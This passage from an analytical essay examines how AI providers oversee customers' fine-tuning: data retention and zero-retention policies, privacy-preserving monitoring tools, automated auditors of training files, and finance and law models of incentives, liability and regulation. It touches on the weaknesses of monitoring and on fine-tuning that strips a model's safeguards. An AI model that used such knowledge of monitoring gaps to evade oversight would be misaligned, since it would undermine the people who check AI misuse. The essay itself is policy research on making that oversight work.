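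A hospital's training file may contain patient records, and a law firm's may contain advice to clients. Such a file can reveal more than ordinary traffic because the fine-tuner has picked good examples of its work and paired each with the answer it wants. A competitor who read it could learn how the company does its job.

A provider can avoid handling such material by refusing it. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers to upload legally protected data, including health and financial information, to its hosted service. That reduces the company's exposure, but the hospital has to remove the protected information first or train its model elsewhere.

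Other providers offer zero data retention, under which they do not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Requests through its main text interfaces are eligible for this exclusion. Fine-tuning jobs are not, and OpenAI stores training files until the customer deletes them. A customer may therefore be able to use a tuned model without OpenAI recording its conversations, even though OpenAI holds the training file.

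Under zero retention, the provider can check each request as it arrives but cannot compare it with earlier ones. Zero retention would have hidden the link between the two requests about the campaign against Takaichi.

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then review flagged content. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest company but also gives a dishonest one a chance to stop or switch providers.

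Anthropic initially prioritized monitoring over zero data retention. From June 2026, its 30-day retention rule for Covered Models applied even to customers who had zero retention for other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* let only a small group of approved reviewers read conversations, and only if a conversation was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The reviewers' software prevented copying and recorded every access in a log they could not alter.

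Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced a way to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. At the time, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy. In November, Anthropic began carrying out its plan to let customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Competition for customers who value privacy seems to limit how much monitoring a provider can require on its own.

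### Monitoring without reading everything

One partial remedy is to analyse logs in aggregate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, because a small group might identify someone, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts then read the descriptions instead of the conversations. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

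Anthropic used Clio, its tool for summarising groups of similar conversations, to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio is much less suited to finding one person planning an attack, because the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare behaviour. It also cannot analyse logs that nobody kept. A description such as "drafting leases for aircraft" may be enough to reveal a small company's main product. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, so privacy then depends on who has access.

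Aggregate analysis may be more useful for catching accidents than misuse. If a hundred honest fine-tuners use the same public dataset and their models all lose some safeguards, the provider should easily see the pattern without reading any company's private examples.

A second approach leaves the logs with the customer and lets software search them. In Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer also holds the encryption keys. Metz reports that the cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software over the logs for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible attack, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations involved. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data. Eight members of a US financial-sector group helped define when a person may look at the logs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards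 lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

These systems should work well when the customer is honest and the misuse comes from an employee, an end user or someone with a stolen key. They are weaker when the customer is responsible, because the customer receives the detailed alert and holds the evidence. The provider can suspend the account but cannot check whether the alert is right. When misuse is rare, most alerts may be false, so the provider has to choose between punishing innocent customers and ignoring warnings. If customers do not share the systems' mistakes, the provider's engineers also have fewer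 to learn from.

Sealed hardware would hide the data from the provider even during processing. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so the customer can check the program before sending any data. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing what it calls private inference, which has the same aim.

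A provider could run an auditing agent on a training file inside such hardware and receive only a risk score. That would preserve much of the benefit that Egler and colleagues found in giving an auditor the data. But the provider would still learn who submitted the job, when, and roughly how large it was. The provider would also miss anything the agent failed to look for, and a human reviewer could not read the passages that led to a high score. If the agent explained its score, the explanation could leak the data. The hardware is also imperfect, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier processors of this kind.

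An independent auditor can read the evidence and explain a false alarm, but the customer then has to trust the auditor with its secrets. A law firm may need its clients' consent even to share files with an auditor. Calling in the auditor only after an alert, and showing it only the material that triggered the alert, would be better than having it inspect every file. An auditor used this way would still miss any harm that the software had not flagged.

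### Dependence on an informed provider

A provider could use what it learns to compete with its customers. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technology, but it may use "usage data", such as technical and diagnostic information, for any lawful purpose, including developing new products. Usage data excludes prompts and training examples, but the provider could still infer that a product is succeeding from the number of jobs a customer runs and the growth in its traffic. Customers may not use the service to develop a competing product.

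Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1992), Raghuram Rajan models an owner who borrows to start a project and whose effort affects its chance of success. Partway through, the bank that lent the money learns how the project is going, but outside lenders do not. The bank can use this knowledge to stop a project that is no longer worth funding. It can also threaten to withhold money from a good project unless the owner gives up part of the profit.

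The owner cannot easily switch to another lender. Suppose 80% of borrowers will repay a €100 loan and 20% will repay nothing. Ignoring interest, a rival that cannot tell them apart must ask each borrower to repay €125 to break even (0.8 × €125 = €100). The bank knows which borrowers are good, so it can ask them to repay €124 and still keep them, making a profit of €24 each. The rival may ask for even more, or refuse to lend, because the borrowers who come to it may be the ones the bank did not want.

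Monitoring therefore leads the owner to work less hard, because the owner expects the bank to take part of any success. In Rajan's model, the owner can reduce the bank's power by borrowing partly from lenders who do not monitor, but then gives up some of the benefit of an informed lender.

Fine-tuners are tied to a provider for a different reason. A rival provider that is paid for each job has little need to know whether the customer's business is sound, but the customer cannot bring a hosted tuned model along. If retraining and retesting elsewhere would cost $30,000, the current provider could charge up to that much extra before leaving would save the customer money, even if the provider had never read the customer's logs. Monitoring could make this worse by showing the provider how valuable the model is to the customer. Published prices make it harder to charge one customer more, but large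 customers often negotiate their own terms.

Rajan's argument about rivals applies more directly to customers a provider has banned. Other providers may assume the ban was justified, and the effect is stronger when providers share information about bans. A wrongly banned company could then be unable to buy the service anywhere.

A fine-tuner can reduce its dependence on a provider by keeping its own copy of the training data and tests. It can also split its work between two providers, though each then sees less of any misuse. Downloading the weights reduces dependence the most, because nobody can raise the price of a model that the fine-tuner runs itself, but it also ends nearly all of the provider's oversight.

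### OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026 a dispute over Cursor, an AI coding tool, showed how a provider can use its power over access. The dispute was about OpenAI's ordinary models, not fine-tuning. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and not supply it with future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also wanted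 to make sure that customers used Astra, its forthcoming model, as agreed.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could have kept using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts.

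OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access at the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

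It is hard to tell how much of this was oversight and how much was bargaining. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind or what the new protections are. OpenAI had a plausible safety reason to want better terms, but it also sells its own coding tools and had just seen a large customer join a competitor.

The case supports only part of Rajan's model. OpenAI's stated reasons came from earlier disputes and court testimony, not from monitoring Cursor. Nothing public shows that OpenAI extracted a higher price. Cursor also had other models to offer its users. A company whose product runs on one hosted fine-tuned model would have been in a much weaker position with the same 76 days' notice, because its users could not get that model through their own accounts.

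Some fine-tuners may get less notice than Cursor did. Thinking Machines Lab can end its agreement with a customer if a competitor buys that customer. A broader clause lets it limit or terminate access at any time without notice. It usually caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, which could be far less than the cost of losing a product.

### When close oversight discourages effort

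*Large Shareholders, Monitoring, and the Value of the Firm* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi, 1997) shows how oversight can reduce effort even when each intervention is justified. In its model, a manager works to find good projects, and a large shareholder monitors the manager and may overrule the choice of project. The shareholder gains from overruling a choice that suits the manager better than the company. But a manager who expects this has less reason to look for projects.

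An invented example shows the trade-off. If the manager finds a project and chooses how to run it, the company earns 40 and the manager gets a personal benefit, such as prestige, worth 20. If the shareholder overrules the manager, the company earns 100 and the manager's benefit falls to 5. The manager's chance of finding a project is the manager's expected benefit divided by 25.

| How often the shareholder overrules | Chance of finding a project | Average earnings from a project | Company's expected earnings |
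|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| One time in three | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| Two times in three | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| Always | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The company does best when the shareholder intervenes occasionally. But a shareholder's promise to hold back is hard to believe, because the shareholder gains by taking over once the manager has found a project. Burkart and colleagues argue that spreading shares among more owners can solve this, since a shareholder with a smaller stake has less reason to monitor.

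Blocked tuning jobs could discourage fine-tuners in a similar way. Suppose a company would spend $20,000 preparing data for a model worth $25,000. With a 1% chance that the provider would wrongly and permanently block the model, its expected value would be $24,750, so the company would still expect to gain. The project would stop being worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 20%. A low rate of false alarms should therefore deter few fine-tuners, mostly those whose projects were barely profitable.

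The risk is much higher for people whose harmless data looks dangerous. If organisations like Ayala's give up on training their classifiers, there will be fewer tools for recognising violent text, so a check meant to improve safety could weaken it elsewhere. Delays can also matter, since a customer who retrains every month and waits two days for approval uses an outdated model about 7% of the time. That is a nuisance for a company sorting insurance claims, but more serious for one trying to keep up with new kinds of fraud.

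A provider has less reason than the shareholder to interfere too much, because it usually loses money when it blocks a harmless job. But if it faced a large fine for missing a harmful job, it would tend to block on slight suspicion, since the customer would bear most of the losses from false alarms. Nobody appears to have measured how many harmless projects fine-tuners abandon for this reason. Some fine-tuners would probably move to open weights instead, where they could continue their work but no provider could warn them about accidental damage.

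### Terms that limit the costs

The agreement should let the provider use monitoring data only to detect and deal with specified harms. This limit should also cover summaries, risk scores and usage statistics, because these can reveal a customer's business even if nobody reads the original text. A promise not to train models on customers' data is too narrow, since a product manager at the provider could still learn a lot from a one-page summary.

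Providers should also keep safety reviewers separate from the teams that design and sell products. Without naming customers, reviewers could tell a product team that a type of dataset damages safeguards. The access log Anthropic described would help enforce this separation if customers or an outside auditor could inspect it. Someone could still pass on a secret in conversation, so customers with very sensitive data may want to hold it themselves.

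A provider that makes an ordinary commercial decision, such as ending a contract after a takeover, should give a customer with a hosted tuned model enough notice to train and test a replacement. The provider still needs to be able to act immediately against serious harm. To prevent misuse of that exception, the agreement could require the provider to give its reasons soon afterwards. If an independent reviewer rejected them, the provider would have to restore access or start the normal notice period.

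A customer who appeals a blocked job should be able to show a reviewer the disputed examples without giving the whole company access. Providers could prevent some disputes by checking a small sample before the customer prepares the full dataset. Ayala's organisation could then have submitted 50 examples instead of 5,000 before explaining why it needed violent text. A dishonest customer could use these checks to learn what passes, so the provider should limit the number of samples and still check the complete file.

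## How finance models active monitoring, applied to fine-tuning

In Rajan's model, a well-informed lender can exploit a borrower, but lenders also have good reason to watch borrowers. A borrower may misuse the money because nobody can fully observe what it does, a problem economists call moral hazard. One remedy is active monitoring, in which a bank or investor watches a firm and can change its conduct. Monitoring is passive when someone only judges the firm from outside, as a small shareholder does when deciding whether to sell.

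Economists have modelled how active monitoring works and what gives the monitor an incentive to do it. In the standard models, the monitor loses money when the borrower misbehaves, but an AI provider may lose very little when a fine-tuner misbehaves, because the victims are usually third parties.

### What a borrower can promise

Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, consider an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a project. Suppose, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, that the project costs 70 and brings in R = 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the entrepreneur runs it diligently, the chance of success is pH = 0.8. Neglecting it gives the entrepreneur a private benefit worth B = 12, such as an easier life, but lowers that chance to pL = 0.5.

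With diligence, the project earns 80 on average, which is 10 more than it costs. With neglect, it earns 50, and even adding the private benefit of 12 gives less than the project costs. Lenders will therefore fund it only if they expect the entrepreneur to be diligent. Because they cannot observe diligence, they have to leave the entrepreneur a large enough share of the proceeds from success to make diligence worthwhile.

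Call that share Rf. Diligence gives the entrepreneur pH × Rf on average, and neglect gives pL × Rf + B. The entrepreneur will be diligent only if

pH × Rf ≥ pL × Rf + B, which means Rf ≥ B/(pH − pL).

Here the share must be at least 12/0.3 = 40, which leaves at most 60 for the lenders. They receive it 80% of the time, so the most they can expect is

pH(R − B/(pH − pL)) = 0.8 × (100 − 40) = 48.

If lenders want only to break even on average, they will put in 48, and the entrepreneur must find the other 22. An entrepreneur with savings of 10 cannot start the project, even though it is worth more than it costs.

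### Paying someone to watch

A monitor, such as a bank, can spend c = 3 to check on the project and prevent the worst neglect, for example by inspecting the accounts and enforcing the conditions of the loan. The most the entrepreneur can gain from neglect then falls to b = 3, so a share of 3/0.3 = 10 is enough to keep the entrepreneur diligent.

Nobody can see whether the monitor does the check either. If it skips the check, the entrepreneur, who now gets only 10 from a success, will take the private benefit of 12, and the chance of success will fall to 0.5. A monitor that receives Rm from a success expects 0.8 × Rm − 3 if it does the check and 0.5 × Rm if it doesn't. It will do the check only if Rm is at least c/(pH − pL), which is also 10.

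After both have been paid, outside lenders can expect

pH(R − (b + c)/(pH − pL)) = 0.8 × (100 − 20) = 64.

The entrepreneur now needs only 6. The monitor expects to receive 8 and spends 3, for a net gain of 5. If monitors compete for the work, one will invest up to 5 of its own money to get it, and the entrepreneur will need only 1.

| | No monitor | Monitor invests nothing | Monitor invests 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
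| **Entrepreneur's share of a success** | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| **Monitor's share of a success** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Outside lenders' share of a success** | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| **Most that outside lenders will put in** | 48 | 64 | 64 |
| **Entrepreneur's own funds** | 22 | 6 | 1 |

The monitor needs no capital of its own in this example because b + c is less than B. If monitoring cost 9.6 instead of 3, outside lenders could expect only 46.4, slightly less than with no monitor. Monitoring would still help, but only because the monitor would be willing to invest 16 of its own money, leaving the entrepreneur to find 7.6. Holmstrom and Tirole assume monitoring is expensive in this sense for most of their later analysis, which examines what happens when banks run short of capital.

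The monitor makes an effort because it will share in a future success. The money it has already invested only determines how profitable the arrangement is. By the same reasoning, spending heavily on a safety team does not give a provider a reason to use it. For that, the provider must gain or lose depending on what its customers' tuned models do.

### The same model with a fine-tuner

When the model is applied to fine-tuning, the fine-tuner is the entrepreneur and the provider is the monitor. B is what the fine-tuner gains by behaving badly, such as what it saves by skipping a safety test. b is what it can still gain when the provider checks, and c is the cost of checking.

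In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, the monitor always prevents the worst conduct, but the AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested detected 56.2% of harmful jobs when it had every tool. How well such an auditor deters people depends on what happens to those it catches. Suppose the provider only blocks the job, and the fine-tuner then submits a harmless one and earns the normal reward. The fine-tuner loses nothing by trying a harmful job first, so it will behave well only if its share of a success is at least 40, the same threshold as with no monitor.

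If a fine-tuner who is caught loses the whole reward, a share of about 9 is enough. With that share, good behaviour is worth 0.8 × 9.05, or 7.24. A harmful attempt is worth the same, because it escapes detection 43.8% of the time and then yields 0.5 × 9.05 + 12. A right to read training files therefore deters very little unless the provider also has, and uses, a right to act on what it finds. An honest fine-tuner whom the auditor wrongly flagged would also lose the whole reward.

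The finance model fits a fine-tuner that is tempted to cut corners, but it does not suit the school app's developer well, because that developer gains nothing from losing the safeguards.

Holmstrom and Tirole also find that firms with more of their own money at stake need less monitoring. This supports checking an anonymous new account more closely than a company with a large business to lose, at least for deliberate misuse.

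A monitor's involvement can also reassure others. When a venture capitalist takes a large stake in a firm, less informed investors may follow because the venture capitalist will lose money if the firm behaves badly. A provider's safety test could similarly reassure a fine-tuner's customers, but a pass is much less convincing if the provider loses nothing when the result is wrong.

### Why lenders leave the watching to a bank

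Douglas Diamond explained in 1984 why many small lenders might leave monitoring to one bank. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) restates the argument with a borrower who needs $1 million from 10,000 people with $100 each. The project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million. The borrower will see which it returned, but each lender would have to spend $200 to find out. If all the lenders did, they would spend $2 million checking on a $1 million loan.

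Lenders that have not checked can only threaten to close the project if the borrower pays less than agreed. The threat makes a successful borrower pay, but an unsuccessful one cannot pay the full amount. In the example, closing the project then destroys the $1 million that remains. This happens one time in five, so the average loss is $200,000. A lender that had checked could accept the $1 million instead.

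Similarly, a provider that cannot find out why a tuned model failed a safety test has to either block both the school app and a criminal's model or allow both. Monitoring is valuable partly because it lets the provider keep honest customers it would otherwise have to cut off.

A bank can do the checking once, for $200, on behalf of all 10,000 lenders. But they cannot see whether it does so, and they would be back where they started if each had to check the bank. Diamond's solution is for the bank to promise its depositors a fixed payment and to close if it fails to make it. Delegation then pays if

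K + D ≤ min(S, m × K),

where K is the cost of checking once, D is the cost of giving the bank the right incentives, S is the saving from monitoring, and m is the number of lenders.

A bank with a single loan does not pass this test, because it fails whenever its borrower does. With two loans whose risks are independent, the bank can use the profit on a good loan to cover the loss on a bad one. It fails only if both loans go bad, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The average loss from closures falls from $200,000 to $40,000 per loan. The borrower pays 18.875% interest instead of 31.25%, and the banker still makes a profit.

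As the bank adds independent loans, its chance of failure approaches zero, and depositors can safely leave the monitoring to it. If the two loans always succeeded or failed together, the bank would still fail 20% of the time, just as it would with one loan. Diamond acknowledges that real borrowers' risks are positively correlated, so a bank can never diversify completely.

### A flaw shared by every tuned copy

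Models tuned from the same base have much in common, so if training on ordinary data exposes a weakness in the base model, every tuned copy may have it.

Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 tuned models, each with a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm in a given year. The provider can pay at most $5 million in compensation. The average number of incidents is ten a year whether the risks are independent or all come from one flaw, but the consequences are very different:

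| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Most years** | Around 10 incidents | No incidents |
| **Chance of more than 20 incidents** | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| **Harm in a very bad year** | About $2 million | $100 million |
| **Average harm per year** | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Average compensation the provider pays per year** | Almost $1 million | $50,000 |

When the risks are independent, the provider can pay for nearly all the harm, so it has a strong reason to prevent that harm. With a shared flaw, the provider pays $5 million once in a hundred years and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Because it pays only 5% of the average loss, it has little reason to look for the flaw.

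A shared flaw therefore makes it more useful for one party to do the checking, but weakens that party's incentive to do it well. A provider that finds the flaw can protect 1,000 models at once. Its incentive is weaker because when all its customers fail together, it cannot rely on the good ones to offset its losses from the bad ones.

Holmstrom and Tirole assume that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together. They call this unrealistic but use it because monitors would not need their own capital without some correlation. For a flaw in a base model, this assumption is still more useful than assuming independence. Tuned models probably fall between the two, since they inherit some weaknesses from the base model and get others from one customer's data.

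In the finance model, regulators have no reason to set capital requirements, because investors will not deal with a monitor that has too little at stake. The victims of a tuned AI model usually have no such choice. Someone who receives a fraudulent letter written with one, for example, never agreed to rely on the provider's monitoring. That is a good reason to require providers of widely used AI models to hold reserves or insurance against a shared flaw, even if the market disciplines banks as well as the finance model implies.

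### When outsiders bear the harm

Holmstrom and Tirole state that their model has no externalities (effects on outsiders) that the firm and its investors cannot handle themselves. Harm to outsiders is the main reason to oversee fine-tuning, so the calculation has to include it.

Suppose a tuned model has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $300 audit would cut that to 0.1%. The audit prevents $1,000 of harm on average (0.1% × $1 million), so society gains $700 after paying for it. The provider compares the $300 with the part of the $1,000 that it would have to bear itself. It will pay for the audit only if

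share of the loss × $1,000 ≥ $300,

which means a share of at least 30%. The provider's share includes compensation, fines, and business it loses after a scandal. It may be close to zero for the fraudster's letters, because the victims are unlikely to learn which model wrote them.

The threshold depends heavily on the audit's cost. The simpler automated audits by Egler and colleagues cost about $1. If one of them reduced the risk as much as the $300 audit, a provider bearing only 0.1% of the loss would still pay for it. Weak incentives are therefore a bigger obstacle to careful human review than to automated checks.

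False alarms raise the cost of an audit. If the $300 audit also had a 1% chance of driving away an honest customer worth $5,000 to the provider, its expected cost would be $350, and the provider would need to bear 35% of the loss.

These figures also assume that the audit prevents the harm rather than moving it elsewhere. If 80% of the harm moved to open-weight models, society would gain only $200 from a $300 audit. A provider that bore 30% of the loss on its own service would still pay for the audit, because it would not be liable for the displaced harm. Liability can therefore lead providers to spend money pushing criminals towards unmonitored models.

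### Liability, insurance and a legal duty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's principle, from the economics of accident law, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any that bears none of the loss will do too little. The paper concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability this way among the companies involved in an AI system.

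The effect of liability depends on whether the provider actually pays. The table uses the same $300 audit and, except in the first row, leaves out damage to the provider's reputation.

| Arrangement | What the provider saves by auditing | Does it audit? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability, but a scandal costs it 5% of the harm | $50 | No |
| Liable for all the harm | $1,000 | Yes |
| Liable, but only one claim in five succeeds | $200 | No |
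| Liable, but it has only $200,000 to pay with | $200 | No |
| Liable, with full insurance at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Liable, with full insurance at a premium that depends on auditing | $1,000 | Yes |
| Legal duty, with a $5,000 fine and a 10% chance of getting caught | $500 | Yes |

A court could give the provider a stronger incentive by holding it liable only when it had skipped a reasonable audit. Auditing would then remove its whole expected liability of $2,000 (0.2% × $1 million), rather than half of it. Even if only one claim in five succeeded, the audit would save it $400. This rule requires courts to judge well what counts as a reasonable audit, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

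Dividing the loss between the provider and the fine-tuner may not motivate both to check for harm. Suppose the fine-tuner could also run a $400 test that would prevent a further $500 of harm. It would run the test only if it bore at least 80% of the loss, while the provider needs to bear 30% to run its own check. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division of the loss would motivate both. Lawmakers could make one party liable and require the other to test.

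Insurance ensures that victims of a large incident get paid, but full insurance at a fixed premium removes the provider's reason to prevent one. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to providers that audit. In the example, auditing would lower a premium that covered only the average loss from $2,000 to $1,000. The insurer would need its own information rights to check that the audits took place. Alternatively, the insurer could make the provider pay the first $300,000 of any claim, which leaves the provider with exactly the 30% share of the loss it needs to have a reason to audit.

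Diamond advises banks to protect themselves against risks that monitoring cannot reduce, such as changes in general interest rates. By the same reasoning, an insurer could cover the harm that no audit could have prevented and leave the provider with part of the rest.

A legal duty to audit works even if victims cannot trace the model or the harm exceeds what the provider can pay. But the provider may do only the cheapest audit that complies, much as banks treated vetting shell companies as a formality. A regulator could test the audits with fake harmful fine-tuning jobs, just as a provider can test its vetting with fake applications.

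Liability seems better for ordinary accidents that victims can trace, because it rewards a provider for anything that reduces the harm. A duty is more promising for fraud by unknown customers or a flaw in thousands of models.

### When a rule for fine-tuners lowers safety

So far we have treated the fine-tuner's own safety work as fixed, but in practice each company's effort depends on what it expects the other to do. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this relationship. The provider and the fine-tuner first bargain over how to split the revenue. The provider then invests in building a general model, and the fine-tuner invests in improving it for a particular use. Each weighs its share of the revenue against its own costs.

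Even a provider that could dictate the terms may want to share revenue with the fine-tuner. If improvements cost the fine-tuner half as much as they cost the provider, and costs rise with the square of the improvement, the provider earns most by keeping two-thirds of the revenue. The remaining third encourages the fine-tuner to do work that benefits both. Depending on their costs and revenue, fine-tuners contribute improvements, sell the model as it is, or decline the deal.

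The 2023 model covers only performance, not safety risks or monitoring. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator that can set a minimum safety level for either company. In the simplest version, the product earns 1 unit of revenue for each unit of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

If they share the revenue equally, each gains 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds. Each therefore adds 0.25, the point beyond which more safety would cost it more than it brings in. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

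Suppose a regulator requires the fine-tuner's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, and places no requirement on the provider. The provider can now stop investing, knowing that the fine-tuner must make up the difference. It gives up a tiny amount of revenue and saves all its costs. The fine-tuner does all the work and is left with almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe than before the rule.

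The table applies the published formulas to several rules, with an equal split throughout.

| Rule | Safety added by the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
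| Provider must reach 0.5 and fine-tuner 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the fine-tuner alone makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the provider does better by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the companies divide the revenue, some weak rule will make the product less safe, as long as each company gets a share and costs rise with the square of the improvement. When they let the companies renegotiate the split after the 0.49 rule, the provider took about 88% of the revenue and the fine-tuner made no profit.

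Rules that bind both companies can do much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each wants the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and keeps only half the revenue. The law makes both promises believable, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

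Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, they could produce something like the weaker case, because a supplier that excludes high-risk uses can leave the fine-tuner to comply alone.

The result depends on assumptions that fit fine-tuning poorly. The economic model assumes that safety earns money, but much of the harm from a fine-tuned AI model falls on people who never buy it. It also assumes that the fine-tuner can only add to the safety it receives, but experiments have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can destroy safeguards. Finally, it assumes that everyone obeys the regulator, so it leaves out fraudsters.

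*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds, by contrast, that weak minimum standards do not backfire. It considers one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms pay for accidents, while the provider earns fees that depend on how useful the AI model is to them. The provider may still invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit. Minimum standards for either the provider or the firms increase safety investment, but very strict standards can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

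Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications in the earlier model, including its cost formula and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates fees, so a less safe AI model can bring in less money. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split first, which makes cutting back more attractive. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and neither economic model has been tested on real companies, so backfiring is best treated as a possibility that lawmakers should check for.

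It can also occur in the audit example, where safety earns no revenue. Suppose the provider bears 35% of the loss. The $300 audit saves it $350, so it audits, and the chance of harm is 0.1%. A new law then requires fine-tuners to run a weak test that cuts the original 0.2% chance to 0.14%. If an audit would still halve the remaining risk, it would now prevent $700 of harm but save the provider only $245, less than the audit costs. The provider stops auditing, and the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to 0.14%. If the law also required the provider to keep auditing, the chance would fall to 0.07%.

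## What monitoring by lenders and investors achieves, and what carries over

Economists have used data on thousands of loans and start-ups to test the models' assumption that a monitor with power over a firm can change what the firm does. The main difficulty is that banks watch troubled borrowers most closely, so simply comparing closely monitored firms with others can make monitoring look like the cause of the trouble. The best studies use cases where a monitor gained power, or could visit the firm more easily, for reasons that had little to do with the firm's prospects.

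### When a borrower breaches a covenant

A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement. It may require the borrower to send in accounts on time, forbid it to sell major assets, or set a minimum for a figure such as its net worth. After a breach, the lender can demand the whole loan back, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Lenders rarely do this, but they use the threat to negotiate.

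*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) studies US companies whose loans require a minimum net worth or current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities). If the minimum net worth is $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion differs little from one with $1.05 billion, but only the first company's lender gains new rights. If companies' behavior changes abruptly at the minimum, the lender's power is probably the cause.

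After a breach, investment fell by about 1% of a company's capital per quarter, or 13% below its earlier level. The result was nearly the same for companies close to the threshold. New customers of a lender cut investment by 1.7% of capital, while long-standing customers cut it by only 0.2%. Companies with a single lender cut back far more than those that borrowed from a large group. Chava and Roberts conclude that the lender's new rights matter most where the lender knows the borrower least or has most reason to doubt the borrower's incentives.

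*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012), a larger study, searched the regulatory filings of US non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. In any given year, between 10% and 20% of the companies reported a breach. An earlier draft (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) has more detail on what happened next. Among larger companies, the chance of the chief executive being forced out rose from about 1.5% per quarter before a breach to nearly 4% in the quarter after it. Operating cash flow had been falling for five quarters, but within three quarters it recovered by an annualized 5% of assets. In the months after the breach became public, the companies' shares earned about 5% a year more than comparable investments.

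Companies often recover from a bad year without lenders stepping in. Nini and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it could not explain the improvement. Still, a gradual recovery is harder to attribute to lenders than a sudden cut in investment at the threshold.

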